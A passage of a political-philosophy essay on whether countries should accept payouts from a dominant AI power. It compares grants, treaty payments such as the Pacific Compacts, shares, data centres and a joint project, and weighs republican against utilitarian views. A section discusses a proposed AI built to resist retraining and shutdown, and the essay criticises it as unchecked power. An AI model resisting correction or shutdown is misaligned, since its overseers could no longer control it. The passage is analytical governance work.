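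He also observes, in *Compensation and redistribution*, that compensation normally restores an earlier state of affairs, whereas redistribution is meant to change it. If AI wiped out all earnings in two countries where people used to earn 2,000 and 40,000 dollars a year, a hegemon that compensated them exactly would pay people in the richer country twenty times as much. One that redistributed might pay everyone 20,000 dollars, ten times what people in the poorer country used to earn.

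Before the race, both countries lived in a world without a hegemon, and neither payment would restore that. Strictly speaking, compensating them for its loss would require the hegemon to give up some of its power. But for many poor people, the earlier world was not worth restoring.

A hegemon might deny that it owed anyone compensation. Goodin accepts that governments may impose some losses without paying for them. Nobody expects inspectors to compensate the owner of an unsanitary restaurant that they close, or health authorities to make up the lost wages of people quarantined with smallpox. If other countries' AI projects were dangerous, a hegemon that shut them down could compare itself to a restaurant inspector and call its payouts generosity. But inspectors enforce rules that apply to every restaurant, and voters can remove the government that sends them. The hegemon would shut down its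 competitors' projects without anyone inspecting its own.

Goodin's scheme also includes policies that are impermissible even with compensation. Slavery is an obvious candidate, because paying slaves well would not make it acceptable to own them. Republicans who think rule by a hegemon is similar need to show that it shares whatever makes compensation insufficient for slavery, and the case of the contented teacher makes that harder.

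### How payouts could deepen dependence

A payout could also increase the hegemon's power over the people it pays, even if the hegemon didn't intend that. One way is through the loss of skills. Kulveit and colleagues predict that once people expect machines to take over a kind of work, firms will stop training for it and students will stop choosing it, even before the machines are ready. They expect this "anticipatory disinvestment" to make the machines take over sooner, because fewer skilled people will be available.

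Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who could run its power grid without foreign AI, and it stops training new ones. If a tenth of the remaining engineers leave the profession each year, 349 will be left after ten years and 122 after twenty. Losing the hegemon's AI services would be a serious nuisance in the first year, but after twenty years the country might not be able to run its grid without them.

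The payout is only partly to blame for this. Cheap AI would empty the engineering colleges even if nobody received money, and a sensible government could spend some of its payout on keeping them open. But the payout removes much of the pressure to do so, since nobody needs an engineer's wages and the grid works well without engineers.

Krook extends the worry from technical skills to judgement. He expects people who let AI make their decisions to lose the habits of critical thinking and even of caring for one another. This is a prediction about an AI that can outdo people at almost everything, so present experience can't settle it. If he is right, recipients would become less able to notice that they had grown dependent or to organise a response.

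Payouts can also set recipients against each other. Suppose a hegemon divides 300 a year equally among ten countries, and all ten would like a treaty that limits its power. If nine demand one together, the hegemon can take 10 from each of them and give the 90 to the tenth, whose payment rises from 30 to 120. Each country then has a reason to be the one that stays quiet about the treaty and praises the hegemon. A hegemon that paid fixed, equal shares would not create this temptation.

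Countries already face a milder version of this problem. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that poorer countries face growing strain as they choose between the United States and China for allies and suppliers. They add that past schemes rarely reduced imbalances of power. In global health, for example, countries that supplied genetic material for research usually did not receive the benefits of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. The paper's remedy is bargaining power. It suggests that India might be able to demand a share on its own terms because it is a huge market for technology companies. This leverage depends on the companies still wanting customers.

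Governments might also come to need their citizens less. According to Kulveit and colleagues, states have served their citizens tolerably well partly because they depended on those citizens for taxes, work and military service. Even a dictator needs police officers who are willing to follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. A rentier government can tax its people lightly and buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and its citizens tend to take less part in politics.

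*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument. It is named after the "resource curse", the tendency of some resource-rich countries to serve ordinary people poorly. If powerful actors earn their income from AI instead of human work, they get little return on schooling people or paying them wages. A hegemon's own government would face this temptation to neglect its people, and so would any government that depended on the hegemon's payouts.

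The analogy with oil has limits. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, although it was a stable democracy before it found any. Drago himself said on the Limitless Podcast that weaker incentives to care about ordinary people do not guarantee that governments will neglect them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under advanced AI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

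Redistribution by the state could shift power from citizens to the government. If a million taxpayers who each pay 5,000 dollars a year stop working in protest, the government loses 5 billion dollars. If a million people who each receive 20,000 dollars a year stop doing anything, the government loses nothing, and it can save 20 billion dollars by cutting them off. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as moving the burden, since people who depended on an economy that no longer needs them would instead depend on a state that doesn't need them either.

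They still recommend taxing AI revenues, partly to pay people and partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors, and they want stronger democratic processes. But they expect measures to limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they fear.

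Their case rests on historical patterns and incentives, because no economy has yet replaced most human work. They cite figures showing that American workers' share of national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, through several waves of automation. They think AI will be different because it could replace human thought in general, leaving workers without more complex jobs to move into. If they are wrong, citizens will keep much of the influence that comes from being needed.

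### Protection from other masters

Poverty also leaves people at others' mercy, and payouts could free them. Suppose a farmer owes a moneylender 400 dollars, and the lender can demand it back at any time. So the farmer sells him the harvest at whatever price the lender names, votes as he suggests, and sends a daughter to clean his house. If the hegemon starts sending the farmer 500 dollars a year, he can pay off the debt, sell his next harvest to someone else and bring his daughter home, and he would not think the money had made him less free.

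Republicans have good reason to agree with him, because someone with a secure income can refuse a bad job, leave a violent husband or ignore a landlord's hints about how to vote. Goodin defends ordinary welfare payments on related grounds. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, he argues that one of the main justifications for the welfare state is the security it gives people by smoothing out their earnings, so that they know better what to expect.

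The money provides this kind of security only if people can count on it. A pensioner in a welfare state usually has a legal claim she can take to a tribunal, but the farmer has none. The payments protect him from the moneylender while they last, but if they stop after he has sold his plough, he may end up owing more than before.

Whether the payout leaves the farmer freer on the whole depends on what the hegemon could do to him without it. A complete hegemon could already crash his bank, overthrow his government or flatten his village. Paying him gives it one more way to hurt him, but this adds little to the power it already had. The payout also ends the moneylender's power over him. If he refused the money, he would be poorer and in debt, and the hegemon would still dominate him. So even if the republican argument is sound, it gives him no reason to turn the payout down.

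Payouts threaten independence more when they come from a power that recipients could otherwise have resisted. Suppose a leading AI company couldn't attack the farmer's country or shut down its services, and its only hold over him was the money. Accepting would then reduce his freedom more than accepting the hegemon's money would, because most of the company's power over him would come from the payout. The threat is perhaps greatest before the race is over, when a country might give up its own engineers or chip factories in exchange for payouts.

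The payout also affects people differently depending on where they start. A teacher in a prosperous democracy has savings, legal protection at work and a government she can help vote out. She has few petty masters the money could free her from, and she has more self-government to lose than the farmer does.

Republicans can also point out that the farmer might have escaped the moneylender by outliving him, moving away, or joining other debtors to win a law against such loans. People have escaped masters of this kind before. A hegemon might never lose its position, and the farmer's grandchildren would then be born under it and know no other arrangement. The payout could therefore free him from a harsh domination he had some hope of ending, but put him under a much milder one that nobody could end. That may still be a good exchange for a man whose daughter is cleaning the lender's house, though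 his grandchildren would have no part in making it.

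## Which payouts would leave recipients less dependent?

A farmer who uses a dominant AI power's money to pay off his moneylender is still vulnerable to that power. How vulnerable he is depends partly on the form the money takes, because it is easier to stop a yearly cheque than to take back a company share or a board seat. Payout designs can be compared by asking who can stop the payout, whether it would survive if recipients lost the leverage that won it, whether a recipient could leave and still live tolerably, and whether it gives recipients a say over the AI itself.

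### Income as a right

Republicans have mostly asked such questions about poverty within one country. A poor man who lives on a rich neighbour's charity is at the neighbour's mercy. A welfare office frees him from the neighbour, but then the official who judges whether he is trying hard enough to find work has power over him. As *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) explains, this worry about bureaucracies led some republicans to favour a basic income, a regular sum that everyone gets without having to earn or qualify for it.

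Pettit made a republican case for a right to a basic income in 2007. Lovett (2009) argues in *Domination and Distributive Justice* that anyone who wants to minimise domination is committed to some form of unconditional basic income. If everybody gets the money, no official can use it to reward or punish anyone. Some republicans would also write the income into the constitution, so that a new government could not abolish it with an ordinary vote.

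The main benefit is the power to leave a bad employer. Suppose a worker earns 1,500 dollars a month and needs 900 to live on. A basic income of 300 would make her a little richer, but one of 900 would let her resign. *Work, Domination, and the False Hope of Universal Basic Income* (2020) makes this point against people who expect too much from small grants. The grant has to be large enough to make a worker's threat to leave credible. It also has to be secure, because a worker who expects the next government to halve her grant would be unwise to rely on it and resign.

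Breen (2017), in *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control*, describes a dispute among republicans about whether workers' power to leave their jobs is enough. Pettit and Lovett think it is, provided that workers have a basic income and the usual regulations stay in place. Other republicans want workers to have a say in running the firm.

The second group has the better case when the payer is a hegemon. A basic income frees a worker from her employer because someone else pays it, but it cannot free her from the payer. If a hegemon paid the income, making it unconditional would stop the hegemon's clerks from picking on individuals, but the hegemon could still abolish the whole scheme.

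In a constitutional state, judges, officials and voters protect a right to an income. Nobody outside a hegemon could protect the right in these ways. The hegemon's own courts and legislature might enforce it, or powerful insiders might defend it because they benefit from it too. Recipients might hold assets that the hegemon cannot reach, or keep some means of stopping its machines. The designs below combine these protections in different ways, and an agreement between the United States and three Pacific countries shows how well some of them have worked.

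### The Compacts of Free Association

The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau came under American administration after the Second World War. In 1978 they turned down becoming US territories or commonwealths. They are now sovereign states, bound to the United States by treaties called Compacts of Free Association. Voters in the Marshall Islands and Micronesia approved their Compacts, which then took effect in 1986. Palau's took effect in 1994. The three countries together have about 136,000 residents, according to their latest censuses.

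Under the Compacts, the United States must defend the islands, which have no armed forces, and may set up military bases there. It can keep other countries' forces out and block any island policy it considers inconsistent with its duty of defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freely Associated States and Issues for Congress* (2024).

The islands receive money in return. GAO's *Compacts of Free Association* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, puts American grants and trust fund contributions at more than 6 billion dollars through 2043, or roughly 2,400 dollars a year for each resident. In 2022 American assistance of all kinds supplied 31 per cent of the Marshall Islands' government revenue, 36 per cent of Palau's, and at least half the revenue of each of Micronesia's four states.

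US economic assistance to the Marshall Islands runs for a fixed term, while most of the defence provisions in their agreement have no end date. The United States can use its missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll until 2066, and has an option on another 20 years. So every couple of decades the islands have to negotiate for money with a partner that already has its military rights.

These negotiations have twice overrun. The first economic term for Micronesia and the Marshall Islands expired in 2001, and a two-year extension funded the two governments while they bargained. The second expired at the end of September 2023, before Congress had approved a replacement. Three stopgap laws provided some money until March 2024. GAO found that the new grants for that financial year arrived only as the year was ending, too late for the islands to spend in full. Palau agreed a package worth 229 million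 dollars in 2010, but Congress did not fully fund it until 2018.

The Compact payments were sometimes late, but they were harder to stop than ordinary American grants. In 2025 the Trump administration's review of foreign aid left them intact, and Micronesia and the Marshall Islands kept receiving them when the US government shut down that autumn. But officials in the islands told GAO that the administration had cut or ended other grants, such as those from the American public health agency, so they had to find the money elsewhere or reduce the programmes.

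The trust funds are meant to give the islands an income after the grants end, and they could make a future lapse much less frightening. In November 2025 they held 1.98 billion dollars for Micronesia, 1.6 billion for the Marshall Islands and 441 million for Palau. If each fund could safely pay out 4 per cent a year, Micronesia would get 79 million dollars, a little over half its present yearly grant of 140 million. The Marshall Islands would get 64 million, which is more than their 51 million grant, though they need part of the fund for Kwajalein and for the effects of nuclear testing. Palau would get about 18 million against a basic grant of 20 million.

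The islands share control of the funds with the United States, which appoints three of the voting members of the committee for Micronesia's fund. Joint committees with American chairs also review how Micronesia and the Marshall Islands spend their grants, and the United States can add conditions after consulting the government concerned. Late audits and shortages of accountants give Congress some reason for this supervision. But a trust fund reduces dependence less if the donor helps decide when the recipient may use it.

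The U.S. Code's *Territories and Insular Possessions* bars the American government from ending or changing the Compacts without an Act of Congress. That is better protection than Anthropic's foreign customers had in June 2026, when a single official could cut them off. But islanders have no vote in Congress. The islands, as sovereign states, could also end free association themselves, though they would have to replace a large part of their revenue and would risk their citizens' right to live and work in the United States.

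Many islanders have used that right. Micronesia's population fell by 26 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and people commonly leave for better jobs, schools and hospitals. A nurse who moves from Micronesia to Hawaii escapes her country's dependence on American grants, but her departure leaves the country with fewer skilled workers and makes it harder to run without help.

US compensation for nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands is an example of a payer judging a claim against itself. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. In the Compact of Free Association, it accepted responsibility and provided $150 million for a compensation fund, as a full and final settlement that ended the lawsuits Marshall Islanders had brought in American courts. The Marshall Islands later asked for more under a changed-circumstances clause. The US government reviewed the request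 and concluded in 2004 that it had no legal basis.

The islands have still fared better under the arrangement than simple domination would suggest. Freedom House, which rates countries' political rights, classes all three as free. In 2023, Palau's Senate passed a resolution rejecting a permanent American missile defence system. The money has also grown considerably. The Marshall Islands received about 1 billion dollars in grants and trust fund contributions over the twenty years to 2023, and the new agreement is worth 2.3 billion, though the two totals do not cover quite the same things.

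A likely reason is that Washington wants to keep China out of the region. China gave Micronesia at least 209 million dollars in aid between 2013 and 2022, so the United States has to compete for influence there. This rivalry can also hurt the recipients. Officials in Palau say that China limited tourism to punish their country for recognising Taiwan. An AI hegemon would have no competitor, and it would probably not need a missile range on Kwajalein. The Compacts therefore show how treaty payments work while the payer still wants something from the recipients, and they may make such payments look more valuable than they would be once the payer wants nothing.

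### Shares in the companies

Recipients might be safer if they owned part of the AI business. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people, pension funds and governments around the world be free to buy shares in them. It compares this model with a project run by the US government, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of humanity who are not American.

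He supports the comparison with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that world share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. His model is therefore only somewhat less unequal, and he accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence through it. But he argues that they would probably have even less under any realistic alternative, and that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

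Shares can also give people profits without control. Bostrom imagines one class of share with a single vote and another with 1,000 votes. If investors around the world buy 900 shares of the first class and the founders keep 100 of the second, the investors own 90 per cent of the company and collect 90 per cent of its dividends, but they have less than 1 per cent of the votes (900 of 100,900). Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread.

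Under his proposal, foreign shareholders could not enforce their rights against the American government on their own, but rich and well-connected Americans would own shares too. If the government seized the company, these Americans would lose money and fear for the rest of their property, so they would have a selfish reason to defend a rule that also protected a teacher in Ghana.

That protection would be weaker if the government acted only against foreigners. Bostrom points out that Washington can already cap foreign ownership of defence companies and restrict foreign investors' votes. It can also stop exports without touching the shares, so owning shares in Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running for a hospital in Berlin in June 2026.

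Bostrom therefore suggests spreading data centres across several countries, and perhaps adding a switch that foreign governments hold jointly. Suppose nine countries each have a cryptographic key, and the data centres run only while they receive signals from at least four of them. Any six countries could then halt the company by withholding their signals until it respected their rights. If the host government meant to break its promises, it would have a strong reason to remove the switch first, so the countries would need to notice any tampering early.

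### Data centres on the recipient's soil

A country could ask for data centres on its own territory. In a 2026 post for Forethought, the researcher Tom Davidson advises "middle powers" to host secure data centres for the leading American companies in return for guaranteed access to those companies' best models. By middle powers he mainly means liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. He thinks the companies would benefit too, because computing power abroad would improve their bargaining position with the US government.

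If the company or Washington broke the agreement, the host country could seize the data centre. Its gain would depend on whether it could run the models stored there, and it would still have to manage without later models. An AI company can also promise only what its government permits. Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals everywhere, so it would have applied even at a data centre in Osaka.

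Davidson treats data centres as one of several ways for middle powers to keep leverage while AI is improving very fast. He also wants them to build factories, robots and power supplies, buy into AI companies, and make themselves useful to American foreign policy. He does not want them to train leading models, because he thinks they would struggle to catch up. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, by contrast, want a partnership of mid-sized economies to train such models.

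Access to AI might be enough on its own if two assumptions hold. The first is that AI companies capture only a small part of the wealth AI creates, because they compete on price and because AI is useful only in combination with factories, workers, suppliers and trusted brands. The second is that most of these are outside the United States. In that case, a German manufacturer using American AI might keep most of the gain. The argument is plausible for the next few years but weaker if American robots later build American factories.

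Davidson thinks middle powers should use American AI widely, because the companies would then lose more by cutting them off. But the middle powers would also lose more. Suppose a country provides 3 per cent of a company's revenue and runs 60 per cent of its hospitals on the company's models. The company could survive a cutoff much more easily than the hospitals could.

For Davidson, the most important source of leverage is China. If Washington refused to share its best models, countries that make chips and chip-making machines could offer their products to Beijing. He says the threat works only if the alternative is real, and admits that this alternative is far outside what politicians would now consider. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists hedging between suppliers as one of four strategies, alongside specialising in part of the supply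 chain, siding with one superpower, and sharing sovereignty with other countries. It treats some dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable.

Recipients' leverage has drawbacks for everyone else. Davidson lists a greater risk of war, fiercer racing and more difficulty stopping the spread of dangerous weapons among the drawbacks of a world with several strong powers. He still leans towards keeping middle powers strong, partly because a world with one dominant country has a single point of failure. He admits that living in Britain may bias him.

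### Votes in a joint project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) details the coalition project that its note on world government favours in outline. The project is modelled on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network and whose members voted in proportion to their investment and use. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract one or more companies to build AGI and would ban leading training runs outside the project.

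The United States would own 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together own 15 per cent. Later members, including companies, could buy 23 per cent, though companies would get no vote. The remaining 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had agreed not to train the most advanced models and had not attacked members.

Votes would follow equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions would include the principles the AI follows, when to deploy a model, whether to publish it, and who is in good standing. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

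Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so any four could block a major decision. The rule on votes is less reliable. If equity without voting rights was not counted, and companies bought the whole 23 per cent while the 10 per cent carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 67 points, or about 78 per cent. Only the two-thirds rule for founders would then protect the others.

Forethought proposes safeguards in case Washington ignores a vote. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and give each founder part of the key, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. This would protect a stored model better than a running one, which has to be unlocked wherever it runs.

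Forethought thinks the United States might accept these terms because it would give up little. It would share the expense, secure its supply of chips and still control nearly all decisions. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, and Forethought argues that such threats need not be very credible when the demands are so small.

Members would have to replace the interim treaty within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Forethought wants to avoid locking in decisions too early, which is sensible given the uncertainty. But five years after AGI, the other founders might have much less to bargain with than when they joined.

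### Where a payout becomes shared control

The table compares the six designs. The answers assume a country that receives the payout and does not lead in AI.

| Design | Who can stop it? | Does it survive the loss of leverage? | Can the recipient leave? | Does it give a say over the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | The hegemon's government, at the next budget | Only through goodwill | Only with another income | No |
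| Treaty payment | The hegemon's legislature, or its government if it ignores the law | Only if the hegemon's own institutions insist on it | In law, perhaps, but at the cost of the income | No, unless the treaty adds one |
| Trust fund | Whoever controls the board or the place that holds the assets | Money already paid in may survive | Yes, once the fund is large enough and the recipient controls it | No |
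| Shares in AI companies | The companies' home government | Only while that government protects foreign owners | Yes, by selling the shares | Some, if the shares carry enough votes |
| Data centres with guaranteed access | The company or its government, by withholding new models | For as long as the machines and models remain useful | Partly, if it can run the models itself | Little, beyond refusing some uses at home |
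| Votes in a joint project | The strongest member, by seizing the project | Only while other members can still stop the machines | Yes, but it gives up its vote | Yes, on major decisions |

None of these arrangements would be safe from a complete hegemon that wanted to end it, but some would be harder to end than others. A few people could stop a grant with one decision, while emptying a trust fund that recipients hold in their own country would take force or theft. Recipients who cannot get a say should therefore ask for a lump sum early, because they would then not depend on anyone's continued generosity.

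One way to test whether a design shares control is to ask whether recipients could stop the hegemon from using its AI in a way they oppose, such as monitoring political dissidents abroad. If they couldn't, they have only a payout, whatever the documents call it. Low-vote shares fail this test, and so does a trust fund, since a board that controls billions of dollars still has no authority over the AI. A country that hosts a data centre could perhaps refuse to let the monitoring run there, but not elsewhere.

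In Forethought's project, the United States could make ordinary decisions with its 52 per cent of the vote, so the other founders' votes would be advisory. Any four founders could block major decisions, so on those the payout would be shared control. Countries in good standing would remain dependent, because the members would decide whether they still qualified for equity, paid access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty.

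A veto also gives only limited control. Four founders could stop a bad use of the AI, but they could not make the project work on malaria before luxury goods unless they traded their veto for it. And a veto binds the United States only while somebody could enforce it. If Washington could take over the data centres and disable the switches without serious loss, the votes would again be only a promise that it could break.

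### An AI that refuses

In the second part of his plan, Davidson tries to replace middle powers' leverage with lasting protection. If they see the United States heading for total dominance, he wants them to demand a pause in AI development. Washington might refuse, and a pause would only delay the problem. So they should also demand that superintelligence be built to refuse to help anyone crush them.

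The United States could then become as rich as it liked, but its AI would never attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson thinks people in those countries could be very rich and live free of American interference, even though their countries would be less important. In a stronger version, the AI would also guarantee other countries equal access to the best models.

On a hopeful view, Washington would give up little, because seizing other countries is not an important goal for it. In exchange, other countries would cooperate economically, leave American data centres alone and stop making nuclear threats. Davidson says these countries should start pushing now, while they still have leverage. They could ask to see the principles that govern AI used inside the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

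Davidson acknowledges that, to be truly binding, the refusal would have to survive anything the United States did to undo it, including retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws and bombing the data centres. He says this would require "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI", with military and political power passing to it permanently. Foreign inspectors could not check whether the refusal would hold by examining how engineers had trained the AI. Davidson compares their task to predicting who would win a civil war.

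A republican would ask who would then be master. If Americans could still overrule the AI, its refusal would amount to another American promise, though perhaps one that took longer to break. If nobody could overrule it, the AI would have unchecked power over both Americans and foreigners, and Sparrow's objection to a friendly AI would apply. For example, the AI might treat a trade embargo as an attack, or fail to notice that a government was using bribes to gain control of its neighbour, and nobody could correct it.

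Davidson's list suggests that an AI's power to refuse could not stay narrow. An AI that could hold out against the American army, American engineers and every later AI would have enough power to do much more than refuse. If its power could stay narrow, it would be fair to compare the AI to a lock rather than a ruler, because a lock doesn't tell anyone how to live.

A less ambitious version seems more useful. Suppose the United States could remove the refusal only through 18 months of retraining that other countries would notice. Those countries would have 18 months to protest, withhold parts or prepare to manage alone. This would reduce domination without putting an AI in charge. It would help only countries that could still respond in that time, so they would need the first part of Davidson's plan as well as the second.

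Another possibility is to prevent any one party from changing the refusal. Forethought would treat setting the AI's basic principles as a major decision, and it suggests ruling out loyalty to any single country or person. If changing those principles took the agreement of six of the nine founders, and six could also agree to switch the AI off, then neither the United States nor the AI would have the final say. But people or machines would have to defend this arrangement if the United States tried to break it. If the other founders could defend it, the United States would not yet be a hegemon. If only the AI could, those founders would again be at the AI's mercy.

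## How do utilitarians reply?

Even the best-designed payout would leave its recipients partly dependent on a complete hegemon. Utilitarians would ask how much this dependence reduces people's welfare and whether the payout makes up for the loss. They can agree with republicans that life at another's mercy usually goes badly, but they disagree about the cases in which it goes well.

Most utilitarians would say that the retired teacher who lives contentedly on a hegemon's reliable payments has as good a life as a woman in an independent country with the same income, health, friends and peace of mind. On their view, the hegemon's power is bad for the teacher if it makes her anxious, if she has to flatter someone, or if the hegemon may one day turn on her. They object to the power only because of such effects, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

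People often accept dependence for a better life. Millions of workers have moved to Gulf monarchies to earn several times what they could at home, though they cannot vote there and can lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs. It would be presumptuous to tell them they chose badly. But their choice is only limited evidence for accepting dependence on a dominant AI power, because most of them can go home, and nobody could move out of that power's reach.

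The gains could also be far larger than any migrant's. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, try to stay neutral between moral views, but a utilitarian can use their figures. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5 per cent of it would pay everyone alive 40,000 dollars a year. A sufficiently rich state could give everybody on Earth an excellent life for 0.1 per cent of its income. They argue that it might then matter little whether the state gives 0.1 or 10 per cent, as long as it gives something.

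The poorest would gain most from a payout, so richer people can more easily refuse one on principle. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare. On that assumption, an extra 20,000 dollars a year raises the welfare of someone who has 2,000 almost six times as much as that of someone who has 40,000.

### Putting a price on dependence

A utilitarian can turn this into a rule. People should accept a hegemon's bargain if

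G + dK > pL + v

where:

- G is the gain in welfare from the payouts.
- d is the cut in the chance of a catastrophe that comes from ending the race, and K is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- p is the chance that the hegemon abuses its power at any time while it lasts, and L is the loss if it does.
- v is the value of control in itself, which people lose even if the hegemon never abuses them.

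Suppose the payouts have a value of 20 and abuse has a value of −200. If nothing else matters, the bargain is worthwhile while the chance of abuse is below 10 per cent, because 10 per cent of 200 is 20. If control is also worth 10 in itself, losing it reduces the gain to 10, and the limit falls to 5 per cent. Now suppose the bargain also ends a race, which cuts the chance of a catastrophe with a value of −1,000 by 2 percentage points. That increases the gain from 10 to 30, and the limit rises to 15 per cent.

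These numbers are invented, but they show where people can disagree. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter will set v at zero, while someone who thinks that running your own life is part of living well will set it higher. Republicans could set v so high that they would refuse almost any payout under the rule. But they cannot follow the rule and also treat control as something that no gain can outweigh. Goodin's distinction between kinds of compensation doesn't change this, since a utilitarian can accept that a loss is irreplaceable and still give it a weight.

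The rule understates the case for accepting the bargain because it leaves out the chance that people who refuse will lose their independence anyway. Suppose that refusing leaves a 50 per cent chance that somebody becomes a hegemon without having promised anything, and that this hegemon would have a 20 per cent chance of being abusive. Refusing then carries an expected loss of 25, which is half of the 40 expected from abuse plus half of the 10 for lost control. If G is 20 and the hegemon on offer has a 12 per cent chance of becoming abusive, the original rule favours refusing, since 20 is less than 34. Counting the expected loss of 25 that accepting avoids raises the benefit of accepting to 45, which is more than 34, so accepting is better.

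The argument resembles a slave owner's excuse that somebody else would have bought the slaves if he hadn't. That is a poor excuse for the owner, and it would be for the hegemon too. But a government choosing for its citizens isn't trying to excuse anybody, and it has to consider what would happen if it refused.

K and L both grow if the rule counts people who aren't born yet. Human extinction would prevent all future lives, and Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the resources within humanity's reach could support something like 10<sup>35</sup> of them. G and v are negligible by comparison, so the decision depends on whether dK is greater than pL. If extinction is five times as bad as permanent abuse, as in the example, the bargain is worth taking as long as the chance of abuse is less than five times the reduction in the chance of extinction. Someone who thinks endless tyranny would be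 worse than extinction would need the chance of abuse to be smaller than that reduction. Counting future people therefore strengthens the case for ending the race, but it also makes a bad hegemon much worse.

### Does only the probability of interference matter?

The rule treats the hegemon's power mainly as a risk. Republicans think this misdescribes the complaint, because a woman is still in the hegemon's power even if it will almost certainly never harm her. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the focus on risk with an argument that non-utilitarians can also accept. They argued in 2008, as they had in earlier books, that other people's power limits a person's freedom only as far as those people are likely to interfere.

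Kramer imagines a giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than everyone else in his community. He could rule it if he wished, but he prefers to live alone in the hills. By Pettit's definition, the giant dominates his neighbours. Kramer thinks that if the giant will almost certainly never trouble them, they have lost almost no freedom.

Carter explains why an ordinary slave is unfree by looking at which actions he can combine. A slave with a kind master may be able to speak rudely or to avoid a whipping, but he probably can't count on doing both. He has lost that combination even if his master never hits him. This also weakens the republican charge that, if freedom is non-interference, a slave can make himself freer by flattering his master. A slave who flatters his master avoids the whip, but he still can't both say what he thinks and avoid it.

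The two views disagree when interference is unlikely. Suppose one hegemon stops payments to 30 in every 100 of its critics, while another with the same power stops payments to one in 10,000. On Carter and Kramer's view, people under the second hegemon are almost completely free to criticise it and keep their income. Republicans would say that people under either hegemon can criticise it only with its permission.

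*Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* objects that, on the republican account, domination without interference is as bad for freedom as domination with it. The article claims that even Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner, another leading republican, find this implausible. As Goldwater reports, Carter and Kramer concede that on their own view, whether anyone interferes with a slave is a contingent matter of likelihood, and Pettit doesn't think this adequately explains why slaves are unfree.

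Republicans have a better answer, which doesn't depend on how anyone defines freedom. People who know that they live at someone's mercy behave differently, even if he never uses his power. Skinner argues that they censor themselves and try to please him without being threatened. Suppose a country has 1,000 journalists who live on payouts, and the hegemon cuts off one of them each year for something she wrote. Each journalist's risk is only 0.1 per cent a year. But if 200 of them decide to stop criticising the hegemon, the public loses the criticism of 200 people. Counting only the journalist who was punished would badly underestimate the harm done by the hegemon's power.

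A utilitarian can accept all of this and subtract the lost journalism from G. Carter can accept it too, since the journalists presumably keep quiet because they think there is some chance of punishment. Self-censorship makes the bargain worse, perhaps much worse, but it doesn't show that dependence is bad apart from its effects. If republicans say that dependence is bad even when nobody censors herself or flatters anyone, they are relying on the example of the contented teacher again, and it won't persuade people who didn't already share their intuition about her.

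Some recent work narrows the gap. Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free* discusses members of racial and sexual minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers or sexual harassers. She treats people as unfree if they are at risk of arbitrary interference, and thinks whether they are free can sometimes depend on what they can reasonably believe about that risk. On this approach, people in a region that the hegemon had once cut off might be less free than people it had always paid, even if the danger was now the same for both. Boccacci (2023) argues in *Domination and Freedom* that domination reduces the value of people's freedom but not the amount. A utilitarian who accepted this could record the loss under v.

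Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, says that he and Kramer were disputing the meaning of freedom, not whether republican policies were acceptable. He could therefore support checks on a hegemon because they make interference less likely. Kramer's giant also leaves his neighbours alone and gives them no reason to think about him, whereas a hegemon that pays people every month regularly reminds them of what they could lose.

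### What people pay to keep control

If control has a value of its own, people should be willing to give something up for it. Economists have tested this in the laboratory, where they can separate the wish to decide for oneself from the hope of deciding better than someone else would.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) put some participants in charge of a decision that affected both themselves and a partner. The person in charge chose between projects that paid the two of them differently, and chose how much costly effort to make, which set the project's chance of success. She could also hand this right to her partner, and she stated the least effort from the partner that would make her willing to do so. At that level of effort, she was indifferent between two gambles, one with control and one without. Later she put a cash value on the same two gambles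 with no decision attached to either. If she valued the first at 10 dollars and the second at 11.50, for example, control had been worth 1.50 to her. A large majority of participants valued control in this way.

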